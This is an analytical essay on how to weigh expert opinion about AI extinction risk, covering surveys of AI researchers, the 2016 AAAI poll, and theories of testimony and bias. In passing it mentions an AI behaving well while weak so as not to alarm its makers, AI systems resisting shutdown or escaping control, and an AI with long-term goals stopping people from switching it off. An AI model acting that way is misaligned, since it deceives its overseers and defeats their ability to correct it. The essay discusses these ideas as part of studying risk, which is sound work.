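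The philosopher Mizrahi has defended a general version of this position since 2013. He argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak because, according to studies of expert performance, a claim isn't significantly more likely to be true when an expert judges it true. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, objects that testimony never entitles a listener to be more confident than the expert was, and that Mizrahi's conclusion depends on overlooking this. Mizrahi replies that the objection doesn't apply to his argument. Whoever is right, Botting's principle is useful here because worried researchers often give probabilities. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, her estimate doesn't justify anyone in announcing that it will happen, and a critic who accuses her of predicting doom misrepresents her. Mizrahi's view doesn't favour sceptics, since it also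 makes LeCun's confidence that AI is safe nearly worthless as evidence.

A sceptic who has studied the arguments has a better reason to ignore opinions. Yudkowsky explains it in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, you might put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If you see the sprinkler running, you should put it at 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night. Similarly, if a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who know those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Once you understand the arguments yourself, you have little left to learn from the expert's belief.

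Yudkowsky admits that this is never completely true. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that took someone else thirty years to acquire. In the comments, a reader named Robin added that published arguments are often only a small part of what convinced the person making them. Another worried about people who wrongly believe they understand a technical argument, since a single flaw can ruin an argument and a partial check may easily miss it. Yudkowsky himself named global warming as a subject where you shouldn't try to judge the arguments yourself, because there are so many relevant observations that you would do better to work out whom to trust.

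In 2015 AI risk was less like global warming than it is now, because a critic could read *Superintelligence* and the main replies and fairly claim to know most of the case. Since then researchers have run so many experiments on real AI systems that few people can follow them all. A sceptic who has read everything may still be entitled to ignore other people's opinions, but reading everything has become harder.

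Someone who ignores everyone's opinion about AI risk can still hold a view that other evidence could change. A view is unresponsive to testimony if no one's opinion could change it, but it is unfalsifiable only if no possible observation could count against it, and opinions are just one kind of observation. A sceptic might refuse to take anyone's word about AI risk but be ready to change her mind if someone answered her main objection, if worried people's specific forecasts kept coming true, or if an AI system escaped its developers' control and resisted being shut down. Sceptics who said in advance what would change their minds could check those conditions against the incidents of 2026.

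A reader of Wiblin's post attributed this attitude to wartime officials. He claimed that physicists found it virtually impossible to convince them that an atomic bomb was feasible until the months before Hiroshima, and that demonstrations convinced them after expert opinion had failed. He exaggerated, because the American government began the Manhattan Project in 1942, three years before the first test, largely on physicists' advice. But officials like those he described would at least have been open to evidence.

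Someone can also respect experts and still hold an unfalsifiable view. Andreessen accuses people who worry about AI of this when he asks what would falsify their hypothesis, and they owe him an answer. If someone says only that AI may destroy humanity one day, no number of years without a catastrophe will prove her wrong. She can make part of her view testable by predicting what will happen first, such as how AI systems will behave when people try to correct them. But the same question applies to Andreessen. He calls the fear of AI a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and will no more come to life than a toaster will. If an AI system did break out and cause great damage, he could still say that it was only code. His view is also unfalsifiable unless he names some behaviour that would count against it.

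### Discounting opinions in part, or trusting someone else

Most people won't want to ignore opinion altogether. They can avoid the dilemma by weakening both charges, so that concern from either insiders or outsiders counts a little.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Eliezer, where do your strong claims about the causal structure* suggested extending Yudkowsky's account so that experts' beliefs depend on "noise" and "bias" as well as on the arguments. Noise covers the bad influences we can't predict, and bias covers the ones we can. Such bias makes an expert's opinion weaker evidence, but not worthless.

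To see how much weaker, suppose that some share of researchers would be concerned whatever the truth, because their profession has shaped their judgment or because people who were already worried chose the field. The rest respond to the evidence as before, and you don't know which kind the researcher in the example is.

| Share concerned regardless | Your belief if she is concerned | Your belief if she isn't | Chance that she is concerned |
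|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 2.9% | 32% |
| Half | 6.1% | 2.9% | 66% |
| Nine tenths | 5.2% | 2.9% | 93% |

If half of all researchers would worry regardless of the evidence, her concern raises your belief only from 5% to 6.1%. Her lack of concern still lowers it to 2.9%, because a calm researcher must be one of those who respond to the evidence. So a critic can consistently take calm insiders more seriously than worried ones. This doesn't break the rule about averages, because calm becomes rarer as it becomes more informative relative to worry.

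The last column shows the share of researchers the critic must expect to be worried. If he thinks nine tenths would worry regardless, that share is 93%. If most of them turn out to be calm, he has overestimated how strongly the profession pushes people towards alarm. He will therefore struggle to argue both that computing makes people worry about AI and that most people in computing don't worry about it.

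The number of concerned researchers matters too. Suppose ten unbiased researchers of the original kind all tell you they are concerned. If they reached their opinions independently, each one doubles the odds that the risk is serious, and your belief should rise from 5% to 98%. If nine of them simply adopted the first one's opinion, it should rise only to 9.5%. Real researchers fall somewhere in between. So if the computer scientists Matthews met did convince each other, that is mainly a reason to give little weight to how many of them there were.

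Another option is to trust a third group, critics outside the industry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In her view, the press believes people in the industry, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". Someone who agrees with Bender can discount the industry and still learn from these critics.

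An easy test of whether such a person is listening to the third group is how he would react if Bender announced that she was worried about extinction. His view responds to testimony if the news would trouble him, but if he would conclude that the industry had influenced her too, he chose his experts for their conclusions. He would do better to choose them by a criterion that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as having no financial stake in an AI company.

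### Concerned people who dismiss sceptics

Worried people can make the same mistake in reverse by calling sceptical insiders self-interested and sceptical outsiders ignorant. The clearest example is *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is worried about AI. Yampolskiy lists kinds of sceptic and the fault he finds in each. Some are not experts. Others are AI researchers, but he calls them "wrong experts", because someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. Some haven't read the literature, or have read only weak arguments. AI researchers and executives also have careers, reputations and stock options that depend on AI going ahead, and he compares them to tobacco companies.

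Any of these criticisms may be true of a particular sceptic. Together they leave almost nobody whose scepticism could count except sceptical AI safety researchers, who are scarce because of how people enter that field. Yampolskiy writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On that view, remaining unconvinced shows that a reader isn't sharp or hasn't studied the literature, so even those researchers' scepticism wouldn't count.

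Yampolskiy also applies different standards to the two sides. He defends worried people who don't write code by arguing that you needn't work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim and adds that it would be irrelevant even if true, since 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician thought so. Yet early in the same paper he supports his own side by citing open letters that thousands of leading practitioners signed, and by the same reasoning those signatures would be irrelevant.

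Yampolskiy does call sceptics smart and ethical people, and his complaint that everyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to comment applies to both sides. He also replies to more than thirty sceptical objections one by one, so he doesn't rely on dismissing the people who make them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) are more careful about motives in a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, where they write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. But they still classify sceptical views by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", so they assume from the start that the thinking is mistaken, and they attribute some sceptics' lack of urgency to a lack of education.

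People who worry about AI risk can also explain away an AI system's good behaviour. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a dangerous AI might behave well while it was weak, to avoid alarming its makers. This is possible, so good behaviour may be only slight evidence of safety. But anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger has to treat good behaviour as at least some evidence of safety. Otherwise the AI is in the same position as the women in Spee's account of the witch trials, whose good and bad conduct were both taken as signs of guilt.

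### Explanations that fit every opinion

In Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper met admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler who explained away every disagreement. Popper (1957) recalls in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that once people accepted one of these theories, they saw confirmation of it everywhere. They thought that anyone who rejected it was refusing to see the truth, either because it was against their class interest or because they had repressions that needed treatment. Popper once described to Adler the case of a child that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler easily explained it without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to that experience.

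Popper came to think that this power to explain everything was a weakness. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. According to the theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars seen near it by a definite amount. If astronomers had found no shift during an eclipse, the theory would have been wrong.

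People now use money to explain both alarm and calm about AI, much as Adler used inferiority to explain opposite kinds of behaviour. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that when AI executives warn of extinction, they also advertise how powerful their product is. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the warnings of September 2026 a "wave of PR", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. When people in the industry are calm, Yampolskiy says they are protecting their stock options. Each explanation may be right about some people. But a stake in AI can push people either way, so neither alarm nor calm is much evidence by itself that money is the cause.

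The comparison with Popper is imperfect, because he was criticising theories that no observation could contradict, whereas a person who distrusts AI executives may hold testable views about AI. Popper also thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. Charges of bias could become testable too if the people making them said whom the bias should affect and in which direction.

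The investor Steve Eisman has made an accusation that is nearly definite enough to test. Asianet Newsable reports that he thinks AI companies have nothing to protect them from competitors and are manufacturing a crisis to get regulation that would protect them. If that explained most of the concern about AI risk, experts with no connection to the companies should be much less concerned. Scott Alexander made this comparison in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) and reported that unaffiliated experts are just as concerned.

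Wiblin had asked for this sort of evidence in 2015. He accepted that refuting one argument against worrying about AI didn't show that AI was dangerous, because "The opposite of a wrong idea isn't a right one". Other biases might still be leading people to exaggerate. For example, people throughout history have believed that they were living at a crucial time, with a great disaster or a great improvement just ahead. They were sometimes right, as when physicists invented nuclear weapons, but usually wrong. Andreessen makes the same point more rudely when he talks about apocalyptic cults. Wiblin thought that both sides had biases, and that accusing opponents of bias wasn't very helpful without evidence of how large each side's biases were relative to the other's.

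Alexander's comparison gives some evidence about how much financial interest biases people who work for AI companies. It can't measure the tendency to believe that one lives at a crucial time, because a professor with no financial stake in AI may be as prone to it as an AI company's chief executive.

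## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Anyone choosing experts without first looking at their conclusions has to decide which field the experts should know. When Brooks dismissed Musk and others in 2017 because they didn't work in AI, he assumed that the relevant expertise was AI research. But the claim that AI may cause human extinction combines several claims, and AI research bears directly on only some of them.

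| Part of the claim | Example of a question | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| What systems will be able to do | Could an AI system carry out a project lasting months? | Machine learning, robotics, cognitive science |
| What goals they will have | Will training produce aims the makers didn't intend? | Machine learning, decision theory, philosophy |
| How institutions will respond | Will companies and governments notice the danger and stop in time? | Economics, political science, law, history |
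| How to reason without precedents | How probable is something that has never happened? | Statistics, forecasting, philosophy |

Suppose a catastrophe requires very capable systems, harmful goals in those systems, and institutions that fail to contain them. A reader who knows nothing about these might put the probability of each, given the ones before it, anywhere from 10% to 90%. Multiplying the three gives a risk between 0.1% and 72.9%, a 729-fold range. If a machine learning researcher then convinces the reader that the first probability is exactly 50%, the range shrinks to between 0.5% and 40.5%, which is still 81-fold.

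One field could show that the risk is small if its part of the claim were nearly impossible. If the researcher showed that the chance of sufficiently capable systems was at most one in a thousand, the risk couldn't exceed one in a thousand, whatever economists thought about institutions. Showing that the risk is large takes all three probabilities, which no single field can supply. In principle, then, sceptics can make their case with narrower expertise than worried people need.

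Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quotes Scott Alexander's finding that many sceptical AI researchers kept saying human-level AI was nowhere near and that nobody knew a path to it. Alexander added that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed. To rule out the danger, the sceptics needed to show that human-level AI would never arrive, or would arrive so late that there was no point in preparing yet.

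### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgment on questions in another field where they lack competence.

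Ballantyne argues that an expert needs both enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. AI risk is a hybridized question, so almost anyone with a confident opinion about it is making some judgments outside their expertise.

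Philosophers go outside their own field, into machine learning, when they predict what goals training will give an AI system. They can read the experiments, but they may lack the skill to tell a solid result from one that only reflects how the researchers set up the test.

Engineers go outside their expertise when they make claims about society or the history of life. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argue that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to wipe out many species more intelligent than plants, so the more intelligent species doesn't always survive. They also argue that AI will depend on people until machines run the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, and that humans could intervene at each step along the way. They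 may be right, but knowing how neural networks work gives them no special authority on palaeontology or economics.

Perhaps none of these experts has special skill at long-range forecasting. Mizrahi, who doubts expert judgment in general, also argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If those doubts hold for AI, a career in computer science or philosophy does little to qualify someone to predict what will happen in 2050.

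Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences and finds that they rarely work. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as when an engineer dismisses all philosophy as speculation. But people usually need to know something about a field to know that it is worthless. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question, but then the trespasser has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

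Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over to the new field. Psychologists have found that this sometimes happens. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at a target under water. Experimenters had explained to some of them how water bends light, and when the depth of the target changed, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it. The new task was very similar to the old one, though. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, including one who answered 36 and explained that he only had to add.

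Ballantyne concludes that experts shouldn't trust their skills in a new field until they have a record of using them successfully there. A philosopher's skill at finding hidden premises probably does carry over to the arguments in *Superintelligence*, but it isn't enough to determine whether a premise about machine learning is true.

A philosopher could learn machine learning, or he could limit himself to conditional claims, which Ballantyne counts as part of an expert's own field. For example, he could argue that *if* an AI system pursues a long-term goal, it will have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and let engineers judge whether anyone will build such a system. He could also ask an engineer to check his conclusions. Ballantyne recommends this kind of collaboration but admits that people working outside their field may not know whether a collaborator's views are representative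 of the other field. Philosophers could consult someone who already agrees with them, such as Russell if they are worried or LeCun if they are not, and they would be reassured that they were right.

Some writers think the charge of trespassing is too easy to make. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post replying to Ballantyne, raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Those boundaries are hard to draw for AI risk because no university department is one to which human extinction clearly belongs. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer.

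Even if Ballantyne is right, his advice to be less confident applies to both sides. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should become less sure, and so should someone who is 99.9% sure that it won't. People can be concerned about AI risk while thinking a catastrophe is unlikely, so his advice undermines moderate concern less than either extreme. Sceptics can fairly reply that modesty isn't a reason to take every strange claim seriously, including the wizard's.

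### The poll of AI fellows in 2016

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, elects fellows who have made major contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. In March 2016 it sent 193 of them a one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The question was when they thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in a quotation from Bostrom as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

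According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) answered a question about when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose the next 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. In September 2016, Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5% of respondents had chosen either more than 25 years or never.

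Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", then found his answer used as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom would have been just as hard to classify, since he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

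Some people who worry about AI risk have said that their concern doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Two of them wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that they expected it later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought that work would take several decades.

The poll is therefore very weak evidence of whether the fellows were concerned. Only the 20 who answered "never" rejected a premise of Bostrom's argument, and even they might have worried about a system less capable than a superintelligence. The other 60 answers are compatible with any degree of concern.

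Dafoe and Russell offered Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers as better evidence. They reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. The question was at least about harm, but "on balance bad" covers outcomes much milder than extinction, so the figure doesn't show that most leading researchers shared Bostrom's concern.

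Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should settle the question with data and that his article offered unique data. He didn't explain how asking experts about timing could show that they weren't worried.

### Why AI researchers avoided the subject

The month before the poll went out, Bostrom had spoken at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who was there, describes the reaction in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. In a panel afterwards, Etzioni got supportive laughter when he said the talk contained no data, though he conceded that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, the association's president,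 doubted that AI would improve itself explosively and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer assumed that most of the field was indifferent and went back to work.

He attributed this to the field's history. Early AI researchers had promised too much, and when their methods failed outside toy problems, funders withdrew and the field's reputation collapsed. This happened more than once, and researchers call these periods AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype and to earn respect with better algorithms for well-defined problems. They also believed that AI still lacked important components. Programs had beaten human chess champions using special-purpose techniques that didn't solve much else, so a new success in a game didn't alarm these researchers.

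If Conitzer is right, the researchers' silence was weak evidence that AI was safe, because people with that history would probably have kept quiet either way. He also gave a reason to doubt their forecasts. Most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until a few persistent colleagues made it succeed, so they had recently misjudged even the near future of their own field. But Conitzer sympathised with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who compared the debate to people responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking only about how to abuse it. Conitzer expected some worries about the far future to prove unfounded, but thought there must also be risks that nobody had yet appreciated.

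Six years later, in *More is different for AI*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to AI safety. People who take the Engineering approach start from current systems and work upwards. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems, such as Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips. Steinhardt found that committed engineers tend to see the philosophers as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most engineering work has no bearing on long-term safety. He had started out mostly on the engineers' side, but with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about zero.

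The labels refer to ways of thinking, and a computer scientist can take the Philosophy approach. Steinhardt came to think that engineers rely too heavily on current systems. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Machine learning is an example, since researchers discussed it from the 1950s but it became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. Someone who knows today's systems thoroughly may therefore be wrong about much larger ones.

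A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for such changes came from engineering, and asked for a case where the philosophical approach had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had different strengths. He thought machine learning researchers by default relied 95% on experiment and 5% on philosophy, and that something closer to an even split would be better. The objection is a good one, because even if engineers' predictions may fail when systems grow, that doesn't show that philosophers' predictions are any more accurate. It is only a reason to be less sure of the engineers' predictions.

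### Closeness and certainty

Brooks assumed that people who work on a technology judge it more soberly than people who don't. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, found some support for this. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that people's trust in a technology does not simply increase the closer they are to it. In the pattern he proposes, the people who produce the knowledge behind a technology are fairly uncertain about it because they know its weak points. People one step removed, such as users and managers, see mainly the finished product and are the most certain. People who are further away, or who oppose the technology, are uncertain again. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance.

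The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe expressed the insider's attitude when she told The Christian Science Monitor in *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on climate models but keeps testing them.

In AI, people who build robots see them fail every day, while an investor may see only a successful demonstration, so builders will tend to doubt that AI could take over the world. But builders also know how little they understand about why their systems behave as they do, and that may make them doubt that anyone could control a much more powerful system. These doubts have opposite effects on how large AI risk looks, and the trough doesn't show which one should prevail.

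MacKenzie's pattern gives some reason to distrust very confident people who are one step removed from the research, such as executives, investors and commentators, whether they are confident of disaster or of safety. This is only suggestive, because he drew the pattern from research on other technologies. He also measured closeness on a single scale, while AI risk has several parts. A researcher who knows exactly how her company trained a model may have no idea how the company's directors would behave in a crisis.

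### How the charge changed

The objection that no real experts worry about AI was already false when Etzioni ran his poll. In his 2015 review, Alexander had listed respected industry scientists, and professors with many highly cited papers, who took the danger seriously. Krakovna stresses how little Alexander's sceptics and believers disagreed about what to do. Both groups thought that a few bright people should start on the problem but that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

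Concerned insiders became much harder to overlook after leading researchers such as Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to regard the danger as serious. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's top experts signed it.

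Critics could no longer say that worried people didn't work in AI. Some accused them of bias instead, as Andreessen did that year. Richards and colleagues answered the statement with arguments about evolution and economics, subjects on which its signatories had no more authority than Richards and colleagues did. Dietterich, by then a former president of AAAI, objected to how researchers measured expert opinion. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction in itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

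Philosophers also disagree with each other. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers and AI researchers who expect self-improving AI to quickly become vastly more intelligent than humans rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Whether someone is a philosopher or a computer scientist is no longer much of a guide to whether they worry about AI risk.

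A critic who moved from the first charge to the second isn't necessarily inconsistent. He may have meant that he wouldn't look into the matter unless experts were concerned, but that their concern alone wouldn't convince him. Concerned people also need to explain themselves if they said in 2015 that credentials were irrelevant and now cite Hinton's.

### Goldman's tests

Since experts disagree, an outsider needs some way to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use if he can't become an expert before he has to decide: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

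Novices usually can't check the technical steps in an argument, but they can watch how experts answer each other's objections. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers to her own, she probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and polished debater can give this impression without knowing more. In the exchange over the poll, Dafoe and Russell did better by this test, because Etzioni never answered their main objection. A novice could also see for himself that the poll asked about timing, not danger. These observations show that the poll was a bad reason to think experts weren't worried, but they don't show that AI is dangerous.

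Goldman states exactly how independent experts must be for their number to matter. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose one expert makes a claim and a second expert agrees with him. If she would agree 80% of the time whether or not he is right, her agreement adds no evidence, even though she doesn't always agree with him. If she agrees 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Many worried people learned the case for AI risk from *Superintelligence*, and many calm researchers learned the same caution from the AI winters. A novice should therefore give more weight to people who looked for flaws in the arguments and would have changed sides if they had found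 any.

Credentials show that other experts have approved someone's training. An AAAI fellowship certifies achievement in AI research, which is relevant mainly to the first part of the claim and to some of the second. Nobody awards a comparable credential for the whole question. If AI safety researchers created one, they would decide who got it, and their field is self-selected.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Everyone knows which conclusion a drug company wants, but a financial stake in AI can encourage either alarm or calm, so checking for financial interests is a much weaker test of bias there. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for novices to detect, because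 the experts they consult all share it. Conitzer described two possible sources of such a bias in AI research, the fear of looking unscientific and the fear of losing money. During the Phoenix conference, speakers at another scientific meeting called for 10% of AI research budgets to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer had an interest of his own, since he held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded to keep AI beneficial.

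Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person in 2001 couldn't check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson in 2016 couldn't judge a forecast of what AI would be able to do in 2026, but many such forecasts are now easy to check. Nobody will be able to check a prediction of human extinction if it comes true, so the record has to consist of predictions about earlier and smaller events. Those predictions also have to be about the relevant part of the question. Someone who correctly forecast the abilities of today's AI systems has earned some trust about the abilities of the next ones, but that record is weak evidence that they can predict whether governments would shut down a dangerous one in time.

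## What surveys of AI researchers show

Goldman advised novices to ask how many experts hold a view and whether they reached it independently. Several groups have now surveyed thousands of AI researchers about AI risk, and the answers can show whether the concern extends beyond people who chose to work on AI safety. Critics could attribute the concern to self-selection alone only if researchers in other areas, such as image recognition or robotics, did not share it.

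*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad was around 50%. When AI researchers answered a nearly identical question in 2023, their median was 5%. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but the organisers thought that much of the gap probably came from who chooses to attend such an event.

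### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what they answered

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. The researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. They invited people regardless of their views on risk, so AI safety researchers could make up only a small part of the sample.

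Almost all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second had three versions, which the researchers assigned at random.

| Question | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
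|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if machines come to outperform people at everything | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The answers are similar but not quite consistent. Respondents gave a higher median probability to a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than to one caused by AI in general, even though the first is a type of the second and so can't be more probable. Different people answered each version of the question, and the difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Perhaps a catastrophe is easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

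Wording made far more difference to questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart. If wording can change their forecasts this much, respondents probably don't have precise views about extinction either, so little should depend on whether the median is 5% or 10%.

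Respondents might type 5% when they mean something far smaller, because they aren't used to thinking about tiny probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those from the usual question. Grace addresses this criticism of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which can hardly all be failed attempts at tiny numbers. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the usual question gets better answers.

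In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes (as bad as extinction) at least a 5% chance. Asked how far concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, at least 13% must have done so while also attributing concerns about AI risk largely to misunderstanding.

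### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the organisation's 2023 survey was larger.

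Opinion had shifted slightly towards concern. The median answer to the general extinction question doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question combined, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so when a few more of them chose 10%, the median jumped from one common answer to the next.

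Researchers still disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts but that this field "can't agree on anything". He is right that researchers don't agree on a number, but one of his readers replied that policy should be much the same whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%, because in both cases the aim is to reduce it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible disagrees with most of the respondents.

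Despite concern about extinction, researchers disagreed on what to do. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The survey is therefore better evidence about academic researchers than about the people who build the most powerful systems. It also predates the incidents of 2026 by more than a year.

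### The charge that the survey was biased towards alarm

Scientific American reported several criticisms of the 2023 survey, including Dietterich's objection to asking for a probability of extinction. AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, and some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies how effective altruists publicise AI risk, said that people in AI were growing uncomfortable with the movement setting their field's agenda.

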